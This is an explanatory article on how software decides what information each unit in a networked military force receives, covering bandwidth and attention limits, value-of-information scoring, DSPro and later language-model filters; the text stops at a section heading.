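# Automated information filtering in networked forces: who decides what each unit receives

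## Why can't every unit receive everything?

Modern military forces collect far more information than their radios can carry, and the radios can still deliver more than people can read, so a person or a program has to choose what each soldier, aircraft or headquarters receives. Automated information filtering is the use of software to make that choice. The software, called a relevance filter, sends or holds back information objects, which are single units of content such as a position, a photograph or a written report.

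A networked force is a group of military units whose sensors, weapons and headquarters exchange digital data directly. It has several levels of command, called echelons. A platoon has a few dozen soldiers, and a few platoons form a company. A few companies form a battalion, a few battalions form a brigade, and a few brigades form a division of ten thousand soldiers or more. In the field, these units depend on a tactical network of radio and satellite links, which has little capacity and often breaks.

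Much of the traffic concerns where things are. A track is a continuously updated record of where one vehicle, aircraft or group is and what it appears to be. A good track usually needs more than one sensor, and *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999) uses radar to explain why. A radar measures an aircraft's distance very accurately but its direction less accurately, so a single radar can only place the aircraft somewhere inside a region shaped like a stretched ball. Adding measurements from another sensor shrinks that region much faster than taking more from the same radar, until the track is accurate enough to use for shooting at the aircraft.

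Headquarters plot tracks on a common operational picture, a shared map display meant to show several headquarters and units the same situation. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next, so an officer can look at a complete map and still have poor situational awareness. *Discerning the Role Context Plays in the Value of Information* (Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues, 2019) takes this three-part definition from a 1995 article by Endsley.

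In the late 1990s the hope was that sharing information widely would let units coordinate themselves. Alberts, Garstka and Stein, writing for a US Defense Department research programme, called this idea network-centric warfare. In its most ambitious form, self-synchronization, well-connected units with the same awareness and an agreed set of rules act together without waiting for orders from above. Their most recent evidence was an October 1998 experiment in Korea, in which real and simulated forces, including Army helicopters and Navy patrol aircraft, used one shared picture against hundreds of North Korean special forces boats. Alberts and colleagues report a tenfold cut in the number of boats getting through, achieved in half the usual time. By 2001 the Defense Department was telling Congress that networking improves sharing, which improves awareness, which allows self-synchronization,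 which dramatically increases mission effectiveness, according to a summary by AFCEA, an American association for military communications.

The whole chain depends on the information arriving. Alberts and colleagues warned that the Pentagon's plans would leave "a lack of connectivity and bandwidth, particularly for that stubborn last mile".

### The shortage of network capacity

Tactical radio is slow by civilian standards. NATO's standard high-data-rate waveform, the scheme radios use to encode signals, carries up to one megabit per second, according to Shephard Media's *NATO adopts high-data-rate waveform for tactical communications*. At that rate, a five-megabyte photograph takes 40 seconds to send with nothing else on the channel. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025) compares a tactical radio with ordinary Wi-Fi. The Wi-Fi link carried 25 to 29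 megabits per second with a round trip of about 5.5 milliseconds, and the radio was roughly 100 times worse on both measures. Connecting to an uncrewed vehicle's control station took about 0.3 seconds over Wi-Fi and 16 seconds over the radio. A unit that keeps losing its link may face that 16-second delay each time it reconnects.

Movement makes the problem worse. *Investigating the C2 benefits of dynamic and autonomous information prioritization and control* (Lorke, Judd and colleagues, 2018) points out that a brigade carries its network with it, whereas a mobile phone network has fixed masts. Terrain can block signals, soldiers can carry only so much weight and battery power, and delays vary from minute to minute.

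Electronic attack also reduces a force's capacity to send information when it has the most to report. For years Western armies in Afghanistan and the Middle East had reliable satellite links and opponents who could not seriously disrupt them. In Ukraine both sides have jammers in every combat brigade and the jamming never stops, although some part of the radio spectrum always remains usable, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Transmitting is also dangerous. DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission* (2026) reports that two US Army signal officers back from advising Ukraine said in August 2026 that an enemy can detect and target virtually any emission within minutes. Radios can be protected by sending in short bursts, but Lorke and colleagues note that such techniques severely cut the amount of information that gets through.

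In May 2026, the US Army jammed its own soldiers' network in an exercise called Ivy Mass. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* (2026) reports that a division used the prototype of NGC2 (Next Generation Command and Control, the programme to join the Army's command systems on one common data store) against an opposing force with a dozen high-powered jammers. The opposing force did best when it degraded the network without shutting it down. Soldiers who knew they were under attack switched on their sensing equipment, but those whose network merely worked badly assumed a fault and kept troubleshooting, which distracted them from the fight. The article relies on the officers who ran the exercise and gives no counts, but its explanation is plausible because bad weather and user error produce the same symptoms as partial jamming.

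Software that has to fit its messages to the available capacity faces the same difficulty. To use a network perfectly, every node would need to know the current state of every other node, but Lorke and colleagues observe that on a low-capacity network, sending this information leaves less room for the messages themselves. When a link breaks, a node can store messages and carry them until the link returns, but a report with a deadline may be worthless by then. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) lists switching into and out of this store-and-carry mode while still meeting deadlines as an unsolved problem.

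### The shortage of attention

Even if a perfect network delivered all the data, no staff could look through it. The same two signal officers said that Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day. That averages about 56 gigabits per second, enough to fill some 56,000 of NATO's one-megabit channels. The basis for the 600-terabyte figure is unclear, and much of the data probably never needs to leave the place where it was recorded. The officers said that the Ukrainians rely on AI to analyse what human analysts cannot assess quickly enough.

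In *The Internet of Battle Things*, Kott, Swami and West (2016) looked twenty to thirty years ahead and predicted that human attention would become a more severe limit than bandwidth. Participants at the planning meeting behind the article guessed that software would have to compress and merge the data by a factor of 10E15, a million billion or more, before handing it to people. That was a conjecture about a future battlefield, but drone use in Ukraine has since demonstrated the general point.

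An older estimate puts numbers on the load at each echelon. Hanratty, Heilman and colleagues (2012), in *Knowledge Elicitation to Prototype the Value of Information*, printed it in this form:

| Echelon | Reports per hour | Time to plan | Time to execute | Area of operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 6,000 | Hour or minutes | Hour or minutes | Village or hamlet |
| Company | 18,000 | Hours | Hours | Village |
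| Battalion | 56,000 | Days or hours | Day | District |
| Brigade | 170,000 | Days | Days | Province or district |
| Division | Roughly millions | Week | Week or days | Province |

The figures come from "Military Data", an October 2010 presentation by John James, credited to the Network Science Center at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Hanratty and colleagues do not explain how James counted or what he counted as a report, and in their 2019 paper they call the planning and execution times notional. The report numbers look calculated rather than measured, because each one from platoon to brigade is about three times the one before, as it would be if one assumed three platoons to a company, three companies to a battalion and three battalions to a brigade. The estimate also predates the spread of cheap drones to small units.

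The figure is still plausible as an order of magnitude. Fifty radios that each send their position every thirty seconds, an interval Lorke and colleagues treat as typical, generate 6,000 messages an hour, not counting any that people write. If a person needs ten seconds to take in each report, seventeen soldiers, perhaps half of the platoon, would have to read without a break to keep up. A brigade would need more than 470 readers.

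Smaller units also have less time. Under the planning rule that Hanratty and colleagues describe, a headquarters uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to the echelons below it. A brigade with 24 hours keeps eight, its battalions keep a little over five, and its companies keep three and a half. Sending everything would fail even on a perfect network, because surplus reports add to the mental workload in that limited time and make it easier to overlook the one that matters.

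### From the radio operator to the priority list

In armies, the people using the radio were once good at filtering messages by relevance. Lorke and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence science organisation, describe how signallers, forward observers and commanders rationed a voice network. These operators knew what was happening in the battle, which messages could wait, and what procedures everyone else on the network was following. They also knew the state of the network from moment to moment, because the other station either acknowledged a message or did not. They didn't need a written rule to hold a resupply request while someone called for artillery.

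Digital radios could send many messages quickly and in parallel, too many for an operator to prioritize by hand. Designers therefore gave each type of message a fixed priority, so that enemy positions, for example, always went ahead of friendly ones. Lorke and colleagues concede that these priorities are sensible and suit many situations, but they object that a fixed list cannot respond to events. Requests for fire support should normally go first, but resupply may sometimes be just as urgent. A vehicle that reports its position once a minute reports too seldom in combat and too often during planning, when its updates take up network capacity needed for orders.

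The obvious remedy is software that adapts as the operator did. Lorke and colleagues designed SMARTNet to set each message's priority, shrink or filter it to fit the network, and decide when to send it. Their first experiment simulated a company attacking a town and compared fixed rules for position reports with rules that changed according to movement and contact with the enemy. The adaptive rules gave a platoon a much more accurate picture of where its members were while it pursued the retreating enemy, but they did worse than the fixed rules during the advance and the assault. One reason was that a moving vehicle reported every 200 metres, so if it stopped just short of the next report, it could be 199 metres from where the rest of the platoon saw it on their maps. The fixed rules corrected this error after thirty seconds, but the adaptive rules let a stationary vehicle go ten minutes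 without reporting, to save capacity, so the error lasted longer.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SMARTNet because the main published results come from runs with no other traffic on the network. They measure the harm from sending less, but not the benefit to other messages. Even so, the experiment explains why fixed priorities lasted. They are crude, but a designer can predict what they will do. SMARTNet was an early demonstrator in 2018, and its designers planned field trials with real radios for 2020 and 2021. In a separate, more recent effort, NGC2's developers are working on algorithms to tell users whether a poor connection is due to a fault or jamming, according to Breaking Defense.

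### Sending and asking

Information can reach a unit by push or by pull. In a push, the sender, or software acting for the sender, decides what the recipient should have and transmits it. In a pull, the recipient asks for information. Traditional reporting up the chain of command is a series of pushes, each of which discards some information. A commentary in War on the Rocks complains that commanders see only "those tidbits each echelon selects", and proposes a common database that they can query themselves.

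When units pull information by requesting it, the person who knows what the decision requires chooses what to receive. But that person needs a working link when they ask, and has to know that there is something to ask about. A patrol will not request a report on an ambush it does not suspect, so warnings have to be pushed to it. With push, the sender must guess what the recipient needs. Many systems combine the two through subscriptions, in which the recipient asks once for, for example, all enemy tracks within ten kilometres, and the system sends them from then on. The recipient must still predict what it will need, and this subscription would miss an ambush eleven kilometres away.

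### Four acts called filtering

People use "filtering" for four acts that differ in what the recipient loses. For example, a drone might photograph a truck parked beside a bridge that a supply convoy will cross in an hour.

The software estimates how much the photograph would improve the convoy commander's decisions (the value of information), based on what it knows of the convoy's location, route, role and mission (the user context). If the score falls below the relevance threshold, the software withholds the photograph. If the software has an out-of-date route for the convoy, it may withhold something the commander badly needed. This error is called a miss, or false negative, and the commander has no sign that it happened.

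Ranking delays a message instead of withholding it, but for the commander the result can be the same. The photograph waits behind more urgent messages. On a good link it arrives a few seconds late, but on a jammed link it may not arrive before the convoy reaches the bridge.

Summarising replaces the original with something smaller, such as a map symbol for a stationary vehicle or one line that merges six sightings from the same road. This saves a lot of capacity and reading time, but it loses whatever detail the software or its designer treated as unimportant, such as freshly dug earth beside the vehicle. Kott and colleagues wanted several layers of software "brokers" to merge and interpret data on its way to people. They accepted that these layers would make the underlying data harder to find, but thought this might be necessary.

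Hiding on the screen happens after delivery. The photograph has reached the commander's tablet, but the map does not show it, because the commander has switched that layer off or the software has hidden it to reduce crowding. A commander who suspects that something is missing can bring the photograph back with a tap, even when the radio link is down. Hiding saves attention but no network capacity. The two problems, limited attention and limited capacity, are easy to confuse because soldiers see information objects mainly on map displays. Michaelis notes in *Platforms for Assessment of Content Prioritization in C3I GIS Systems* that designers of these displays have to select content for the mission and also manage the soldier's attention.

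## How does software judge that a message matters to one unit and not another?

Decision theory gives the value of information an exact definition. Take the expected result of the best decision the recipient could make with the message, and subtract the expected result of the best decision they could make without it. If U(a, s) stands for how good the outcome is when the recipient takes action a and the true situation is s, then

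V = E[ max_a E(U(a, s) | m) ] − max_a E(U(a, s))

where m is the message, E is an average weighted by probability, and max_a picks the best available action. The outer average is there because someone deciding whether to ask for a report does not yet know its contents.

Suppose the supply convoy in the earlier example could also take a longer road. An ambush at the bridge would mean a loss of 100 points, the detour would mean a loss of 10, and the commander puts the chance of an ambush at 5%. Crossing the bridge has an expected loss of 5 points, so the commander would cross. With a report that showed for certain whether there would be an ambush, the commander would choose the detour 5% of the time and the bridge 95% of the time, for an average loss of 0.5 points. The report is therefore worth the difference, 4.5 points, before anyone has read it.

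A relevance filter usually has the message already, so it can use a simpler version. It compares what the recipient would do with and without the message, and scores both choices using the sender's better-informed estimate. If the drone's photograph of the truck raises the estimated chance of an ambush to 30%, crossing would lose 30 points on average and the detour 10, so sending the photograph saves 20. If it raises the chance only to 8%, the commander would cross anyway, and the photograph has no value. A second photograph might then raise the chance to 11%, which is enough to change the decision, so messages can be valuable together even when none of them is valuable alone. *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026) uses this version for simulated rescue robots and adds up the benefit over all of the sender's teammates.

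No field system can make this calculation directly for soldiers. The software would need the commander's 5% estimate, how bad each outcome would be, and the options the commander is considering. Suri, Benincasa and colleagues wrote in *Exploring Value of Information-based Approaches to Support Effective Communications in Tactical Networks* (2015) that a system would have to model what each recipient already knows, what they want to achieve, what information they need and how they make decisions. They knew of no general solution. Much of this information exists only in people's heads, and a roadside conversation can change it without leaving a trace on the network. Designers therefore settle for a score that software can calculate from data it can look up.

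### Quality and value

Suri and colleagues distinguish the quality of information, which belongs to the report itself, from its value, which depends on the recipient. A good report can therefore be useless to the person who receives it. A photograph's quality depends on things like resolution, contrast and exposure, which software can often measure. Software can also allow for conditions. For example, an infrared image usually has higher quality than an ordinary one at night, and lower quality by day. Judging the quality of a written intelligence report may require a person.

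Suri and colleagues' patent application, *System and Method to Optimize Communications in Tactical Networks* (2017), gives two examples of how the value of information depends on who receives it. A very sharp image of a river valley is high quality but worth little to a rifle squad commander 50 kilometres away. A report of enemy scouts just west of an infantry squad is urgent for that squad but does not matter to a drone operator collecting radio signals over a large area.

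The two are harder to separate in practice. The same application suggests giving video a higher quality score if it contains moving objects, and a still higher score if the objects are large, such as armoured vehicles. That is already a guess about what recipients want, since a patrol looking for one man on a motorcycle would rank the videos differently.

Classical communication theory is about how accurately a receiver can reconstruct what the sender transmitted, and it leaves out whether the message is useful. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Charalambous, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) reviews a growing body of research on whether a message helps the receiver reach its goal. In one case it describes, engineers dropped redundant command signals to a drone based on the signals' age and value. This cut the data sent by more than 60%, and the operator's control remained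 just as effective.

### How DSPro selects a report

DSPro is the most fully documented military filter built on value of information. It is middleware, software that runs between the radio network and applications such as the map on a soldier's tablet. Researchers at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Ferrara developed it, and by 2015 they had taken it to Agile Bloodhound, an annual US Navy technology demonstration, four years in a row. DSPro is now a historical system, and some of its designers have moved on to software that reads the content of messages, but most later designs keep some part of its sequence of steps.

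The software starts with the recipient's user context, which each soldier's device sends out. This includes the soldier's current activity and expected times along the planned route. It also includes the scoring settings, such as the relevance threshold and the weight of each criterion.

A component called the matchmaker compares these contexts with the available information objects. When a new object arrives, the matchmaker scores it for every known recipient. When a recipient's context changes, for example because the soldier has moved or has a new route, the matchmaker rechecks every stored object it has not yet sent to that soldier, so a report that was irrelevant in the morning can go out in the afternoon.

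Distance strongly affects the score because most tactical information is about a place. Each type of object has a "useful distance", which DSPro measures from both the soldier's current position and the places on the soldier's planned route. For places on the route, the value is inversely proportional to the time until the soldier arrives. Taken literally, this means a place ten minutes ahead counts six times as much as one an hour ahead.

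DSPro also adjusts for how far away a reported object can affect people. An aircraft has a much wider reach than a soldier on foot, so the software uses the standard military map symbol attached to each object to adjust the range. The 2015 version did not factor in whether an enemy was moving towards the recipient or away. Suri and colleagues planned to add this, and their patent application describes comparing a moving object's projected path with the recipient's expected future position.

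Other parts of the score cover timing and relevance to the recipient's mission, role and activity. Users can also add their own policies. In a published example, a policy on affiliation has a weight of 4.0 out of 10 and gives 5.0 to an object labelled "Coalition", 6.0 to one labelled "US" and 9.0 to one labelled "Hostile". The source of a report and any importance level that someone has assigned to it can also affect the score.

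DSPro scores an object using its metadata, the labels attached to it. If the label on a picture of a truck gives only the truck's position, the time and "vehicle, stationary", then freshly dug earth beside the truck cannot affect the score, because DSPro does not examine the picture itself.

The software withholds any object that scores below the recipient's threshold and sends the rest in order of score. It keeps a history of what it has sent so that it does not send the same object twice. For tracks, the history also affects the score, because DSPro calculates how far the vehicle or aircraft has moved since the last update the soldier received. A 100-metre move scores higher when the vehicle or aircraft is one kilometre away than when it is ten kilometres away.

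The history store only roughly approximates what the soldier knows, because it covers only what went through DSPro. It misses a warning shouted from the next vehicle, for example. DSPro also scores each object separately, so if two sensors report the same target, sending the first report does not lower the score of the second. Suri and colleagues accepted this to keep the computing load small, since a soldier's handheld may have to run the matchmaker. With separate scoring, the load grows only in proportion to the number of stored objects.

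Soldiers in the same team tend to have similar contexts, so DSPro selects many of the same objects for them. It groups these objects and transmits a single copy to everyone on the local network. Some devices receive objects their users do not need and keep them hidden in local storage. If one of these objects becomes relevant later, a short notice is enough to make the device display it.

Suri and colleagues describe three patterns for this process. In the first, information flows from an operations centre to soldiers. The centre holds the information and has plenty of computing power. Soldiers send it their contexts, and it does the scoring. In the second, information flows from soldiers to the centre. An analyst's stated interests become the user context, and software in the field scores local reports against them, sends the relevant ones, and leaves the rest where a sensor or soldier collected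 them. DSPro did not yet handle this pattern in 2015. In the third, information flows between soldiers, who cannot share contexts in advance because nobody knows who will come within radio range. When two devices meet, they exchange contexts, and each then sends whatever the other should have.

### Two reports and two recipients

The example here shows how such a score can distinguish between recipients. Michaelis gives a general formula for the score, which multiplies an object's score on each of several criteria by a weight and adds up the results. The example also divides by the total of the weights to keep the answer between 0 and 10. The affiliation weight and values come from DSPro's published policy, and the other numbers are made up.

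One recipient is the convoy commander, who will reach the bridge in an hour, and the other is a mortar crew in a fixed position 15 kilometres from the bridge. The first report is the photograph of the truck, labelled "Hostile". The second gives the position of a coalition patrol that has just stopped 600 metres in front of the mortar crew.

| Criterion | Weight | Truck, for the convoy | Truck, for the mortar crew | Patrol, for the convoy | Patrol, for the mortar crew |
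|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, including planned route | 8 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Time until it matters | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Mission and role | 6 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Affiliation | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| **Weighted average** | | **8.5** | **2.8** | **1.9** | **8.1** |

With a threshold of 5, the convoy commander gets the photograph and the mortar crew gets the patrol's position, which it needs to avoid shelling its own side. Each recipient saves the report that the other gets. The affiliation policy has little effect here because it gives the truck a score of 9 for both recipients, so distance, time and mission decide the outcome.

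Suppose the convoy changed its route but the software still has the old one, which avoids the bridge. The photograph's scores for distance and time both fall to 1, and its average drops to 4.3. The filter withholds it, although the truck is as dangerous as before and the score for mission and role has not changed. A threshold of 4 would have let the photograph through and still blocked both irrelevant reports, but in a busy network it would also admit many other reports that score between 4 and 5.

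The score also differs from the formal value of information in ways that changing the weights cannot fix. The photograph gets 8.5 even if the convoy commander has already heard about the truck by voice, or if the convoy has no other road and must cross anyway.

### What DSPro's test measured

Suri and colleagues tested DSPro in a scenario based on the Agile Bloodhound demonstrations. A command centre sent information by satellite to vehicles, and each vehicle passed it over a local radio network to soldiers with tablets or phones. The published results cover four recipients served by one vehicle. During the mission the system generated 3,445 tracks and 510 sensor reports, most of which would typically carry an image. In the baseline, every recipient received all of this information.

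DSPro cut the tracks to 997 per recipient by dropping 2,448 that belonged to unrelated missions. Distance had almost no effect, because the researchers set the limit for tracks at 1,000 kilometres so that all four recipients would share a common operational picture. For sensor reports, they tried three useful distances.

| Useful distance for sensor reports | Sensor reports per recipient | Satellite traffic (kilobits per second) | Local radio traffic (kilobits per second) |
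|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 510 | 642 | 936 |
| 2 km | 177 | 470 (27% less) | 481 (49% less) |
| 1 km | 125 | 362 (44% less) | 339 (64% less) |
| 0.5 km | 108 | 351 (45% less) | 329 (65% less) |

These savings are large, but the strictest setting added little to them. Reducing the distance from two kilometres to one removed about 52 reports per recipient and cut satellite traffic by 23%. Reducing it again to half a kilometre removed another 17 reports per recipient but cut traffic by only 3%. The half-kilometre setting would be hard to justify on these figures unless the soldiers wanted fewer reports regardless of the effect on traffic.

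The researchers also ran a simpler program that chose reports in the same way but sent each soldier a separate copy. At the half-kilometre setting, it used 467 kilobits per second on the local network, compared with 329 for DSPro. Much of DSPro's benefit there came from sharing copies, which is separate from judging relevance. On the satellite link at two kilometres, the simpler program used less capacity than DSPro.

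The test measured bandwidth. Depending on the setting, between 333 and 402 sensor reports were withheld from each soldier, and nobody checked whether any of them contained something the soldier needed. Suri and colleagues wrote that withholding a relevant report does more harm than sending an irrelevant one, and warned that results could vary widely with the scenario and the chosen policy. The figures are good evidence that DSPro reduces the load on the network, but they don't show how well it judges relevance, because a filter that discarded reports at random could have saved as much bandwidth.

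### Rules taken from analysts

One source of DSPro's weights is the analysts who already rate reports. Under NATO's standard scheme, an analyst grades a report's source from A (reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if the analyst cannot judge it, and grades the content from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if the analyst cannot judge it. The scheme has no rule for combining the two grades into a single value, and it does not account for the report's age or what the recipient is doing.

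Hanratty and colleagues filled the gap with fuzzy logic, a method of reasoning with statements that are partly true. They interviewed and surveyed army intelligence analysts and turned the answers into if-then rules. Under a typical rule, a report might have high value if its source is usually reliable, its content is probably true and it is recent. A two-hour-old report might count as 70% recent and 30% old, so the rules for recent and old reports would both apply, in those proportions. The program takes the centre of gravity of all the rules' results as the final value. A later version can also combine several reports that support or contradict one another, which DSPro's separate scoring cannot do.

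The original rules represented the recipient's mission only by its tempo, which was minutes to hours for tactical decisions and months or more for strategic ones. To find out how much the mission itself matters, Hanratty and colleagues asked 77 soldiers at Fort Lewis in May 2018 to imagine analysing information for a stability operation in southern Iraq. Each soldier had a list of five things the commander most needed to know and scored four short reports, all from a source with the same reliability rating.

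A warning of a roadside bomb on the unit's main supply route scored 8.33 on average, just below the point on the scale for raising something at the daily brief. A report of fighting on the Syrian border, outside the unit's area, scored 4.8. Both scores are for sources rated fairly reliable, so the difference comes from relevance alone.

When the source was unreliable, the difference nearly disappeared. The bomb warning scored 5.8 and the border report 4.78, which was not a statistically significant difference, even though every soldier in that group recognised that the bomb warning answered one of the commander's questions. An unknown source had less effect, with the bomb warning still scoring 8.0 and the less relevant reports staying around 5. Army experts who reviewed the results compared this to an anonymous call about a bomb in the building, which people have to act on because the consequences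 of ignoring it could be so bad.

These results count against a plain weighted sum, in which a worse source lowers every report's score by the same number of points. The soldiers rated the bomb warning about 3.5 points lower when it came from an unreliable source than from a usually reliable one, but the border report only half a point lower. Fuzzy rules can reproduce that pattern because each rule covers a combination of conditions. It is less certain that software should reproduce it. With a threshold of 6, a filter that copied these soldiers would withhold the bomb warning if it came from an unreliable source, even though the warning might be true.

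### Links in a database

Another method looks for connections between the report and the recipient in records that the headquarters already keeps. Marmelstein, Devito and colleagues (2008), in *Link Mining For Contextual Prioritization Of Tactical Information*, built a prototype called TIPS that searches a command database for chains of links. For example, a report might concern a bridge on a route that appears in a unit's orders. TIPS feeds these links into a Bayesian network, a model in which each piece of evidence raises or lowers the probability of something else, and uses the result to rank reports for that unit.

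With this approach, nobody has to describe each recipient's interests separately, provided that the database is up to date. TIPS also had a more relevant test than DSPro. Marmelstein and colleagues compared its recommendations with those of a group of human analysts and found that they came close. Agreement with analysts is still an indirect measure, because it would not reveal a mistake that the analysts and the software shared, and it does not cover what happens when a unit acts on the selection.

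### Learning from the recipient's ratings

Rules and links both require someone to work out in advance what makes a report relevant. Shopping and video websites avoid much of this work by learning from what people choose, and the US Army Research Laboratory has looked into this approach. Freeman and Rawson (2022), in *Top-K Ranking Deep Contextual Bandits for Information Selection Systems*, used a method named after one-armed bandits, or slot machines. In each round, the program picks a fixed number of items from a larger set, observes how useful they were, and updates its predictions. It mostly picks the items with the highest predicted usefulness, but sometimes picks others at random in case its predictions are wrong.

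Freeman and Rawson had no military reports to test the program on, so they ran two experiments with other data. In one, it had to pick three edible mushrooms out of 30 or 50 from descriptions of features such as cap shape and odour. In the other, it had to pick the five highest numbers from 20 images of handwritten digits. It learned to do better than chance at both. Simple linear regression did better than more sophisticated models on the mushrooms. Neural networks did better on the images, where the link between the input and the answer is more complicated. The best results on the images came from a neural network that made random choices either 5% of the time or at a rate that fell as it learned.

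In *Research on Determining Adaptive Value of Information*, a research proposal from the same laboratory, Pantazis would go further by using ratings from similar soldiers to predict what each soldier will find useful. The method would also account for changes in preferences over time. The proposal has no results.

Applying the mushroom experiments to combat raises two difficulties. First, the program learned only from items it had picked. A soldier can mark a report as useless but cannot rate one that never arrived, so a filter that wrongly withholds some kind of report gets no correction unless it occasionally sends one anyway. Those trial messages take up network capacity and attention, which the filter is supposed to save. Second, the experiments had a right answer available at once. It may take days to learn whether a warning about a road was useful, and the unit may never find out, particularly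 if it heeds the warning and nothing happens.

### Measuring the effect on an estimate

When the recipient's need can be expressed as a number, software can get much closer to the formal definition. In *Mission-Aware Value of Information Censoring for Distributed Filtering*, Calvo-Fullana and How (2022) simulated a network of sensors tracking one moving target. Some sensors measure the target's distance and others its direction, so they have to share results to locate it.

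Each sensor compares its current estimate with the one it would have reached without its latest measurements and messages, and transmits only if the two differ by more than a set threshold. It measures the difference with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Raising the threshold reduces transmissions but makes tracking less accurate, though the loss is small up to a point.

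The researchers then gave an isolated sensor at the edge of the network the mission of keeping its average error below ten metres. A version of the program that did not account for missions failed to achieve this. The mission-aware version reduced the error to 9.72 metres, because information about the requirement spread through the network and changed what the other sensors sent. On average, sensors transmitted 27% of the time, while the isolated sensor transmitted 41%.

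When Calvo-Fullana and How moved the same mission to a better-connected sensor, average transmission fell by a third, to 18%. The target and the required accuracy stayed the same, and only the recipient changed. A sensor near the centre transmitted more than average both times, because it had a good view of the target and its neighbours lacked its ability to measure direction.

This example clearly shows that the value of a measurement depends on who needs it. The example works because an error in metres is easy to calculate. A company commander's need to understand what the enemy will do next can't be calculated in the same way, and a change in an estimate doesn't necessarily change a decision.

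### Filters that read the message

DSPro relied on labels partly because software in 2015 could not interpret free text well. *Application of Artificial Intelligence for Dynamic Military Information Prioritization* (Riley, Whalen and Zlatkin, 2022) describes MISTec, a system that uses an early language model, BART, to sort messages by topic. MISTec starts from the commander's list of critical information requirements, each with a priority. It assigns topics to every requirement and message, counts the topics they share, multiplies each count by the requirement's priority and adds up the results.

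One example from Riley and colleagues has three requirements: combat within the town limits (priority 5), a friendly helicopter entering the town (priority 2) and US or friendly casualties (priority 5). A message that US troops are taking sniper fire in the town gets the topics "combat", "casualty" and "within town". Each topic it shares with a requirement adds that requirement's priority to its relevance. It shares two topics with the first requirement and one with each of the others, so its relevance is 10 + 2 + 5, or 17. The helicopter requirement adds two points even though the message doesn't mention a helicopter. Riley and colleagues suggest reducing such errors with combined topics, such as "helicopter and within town".

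On an artificial set of messages, the model's topics were 94% accurate, but its error rates are more informative. About 22% of the topics it assigned were wrong, and it missed about 11% of those it should have assigned. If all three figures come from the same count, only about one in six possible topics applied to a given message, so a program that never assigned a topic would have been about 83% accurate. Missing a topic affects the ranking. Without "combat", the sniper message falls from 17 to 12.

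MISTec addresses two weaknesses of the simpler filters. If a user thinks a message has the wrong priority, the system can add the correction to its training examples and recalculate in a fraction of a second. It also limits what it sends to what each person can absorb, as well as what each channel can carry. Within both limits, it picks the set of messages with the highest total priority, allowing for the chance that a message gets lost and leaving out anything the recipient already knows.

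In Ferrara, two of DSPro's designers have worked on systems that analyze the content itself. *Efficient Data Dissemination via Semantic Filtering at the Tactical Edge* (Colombi, Dahdal and colleagues, 2024) describes software that avoids sending duplicates, such as two nearly identical images taken moments apart. It converts each image or report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar items have similar numbers. This addresses the problem that DSPro left open when it scored each object separately. However, the software could withhold a second picture of the same road that is valuable because of one small change.

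The group published its successor to rule-based filtering in May 2025. In *Semantic Information Management Systems*, Fronteddu, Ardinghi and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking data by attributes such as origin and assigned priority leaves a gap between what commanders need and what the system can do. In their design, large language models analyse the content, and recipients subscribe by meaning instead of by label. A commander could in principle ask for "signs that someone is preparing an ambush near our route", and the photograph with the freshly dug earth would match. Their experiments measured how accurately the system extracts meaning from data.

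Another line of work uses language models to help recipients search for information themselves. *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (2025) describes models that are small enough to run on equipment in the field and that turn plain questions into queries on a database of information objects. Accuracy rose by 19.4% when the researchers stopped requiring each query to match a reference version exactly.

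A model that reads reports will also receive some that contradict each other. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested language models on 136 military scenarios and scored the quality of their decisions. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the intelligence was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory. The models tended to ignore the conflict and pick one version of events arbitrarily, without weighing which source was more credible. The test measured decisions, not filtering, and newer models have since replaced the ones it covered. Still, a relevance filter with the same tendency would be dangerous, because it might pass on the reports that fit the version it picked and hold back those that contradict it.

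These systems are hard to compare. According to *Semantic Communications*, an October 2026 review, researchers still have no single accepted measure of how well a system preserves meaning, and they use terms such as "semantic" and "goal-oriented" in overlapping ways.

### How accurate the score has to be

The weights in these systems are mostly guesses, so it matters how much damage a bad guess does. Rezazadeh and colleagues studied this in September 2026 with simulated robots searching a disaster area for survivors. Each robot estimates how much a message would help its teammates and sends it only if that benefit justifies the radio capacity it would use. The robots send more valuable messages using a slower, more robust transmission. A base station keeps broadcasting what the team already knows, so a robot can tell when its information is no longer new. The messages are short. Confirming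 a survivor's location, for example, takes 18 bits, compared with roughly 1,480 for a status report in English.

The robots met the same mission targets as teams that reported on a carefully tuned schedule, but used less sending capacity, by a factor of 1.2 to 8.5. The researchers then deliberately made the value estimates less accurate. As long as the estimates still put messages in roughly the right order, the method kept a significant advantage in 20 of 24 combinations of setting and estimate, even with typical errors of a factor of seven. Predicting how each teammate would decide worked no better overall than simpler calculations. Only values that ignored the content of the message lost the advantage, and only in the search task.

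An error in a message's estimated value changes what the software does only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for sending. If the photograph of the truck is worth 20 points to the convoy and the threshold is 1 point, the software sends it whether it estimates the value at 3 or 140. This tolerance for error helps designs like DSPro, whose weights are rough but whose labels reflect some of a report's content.

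It is only a partial defence of them, because the robots in these simulations share a map and each can work out how its teammates choose where to go. A soldier's device has a much poorer model of its user, and an out-of-date route can cause an error of far more than a factor of seven.

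## What reaches ground troops, aircraft and headquarters, and what is dropped between them?

Software that scores messages, such as DSPro, determines only part of what each unit receives. Before a mission starts, planners divide up the radio time and decide which networks will exchange messages. Their decisions can keep a report from reaching someone even if every relevance score is right.

### Time slots and participation groups

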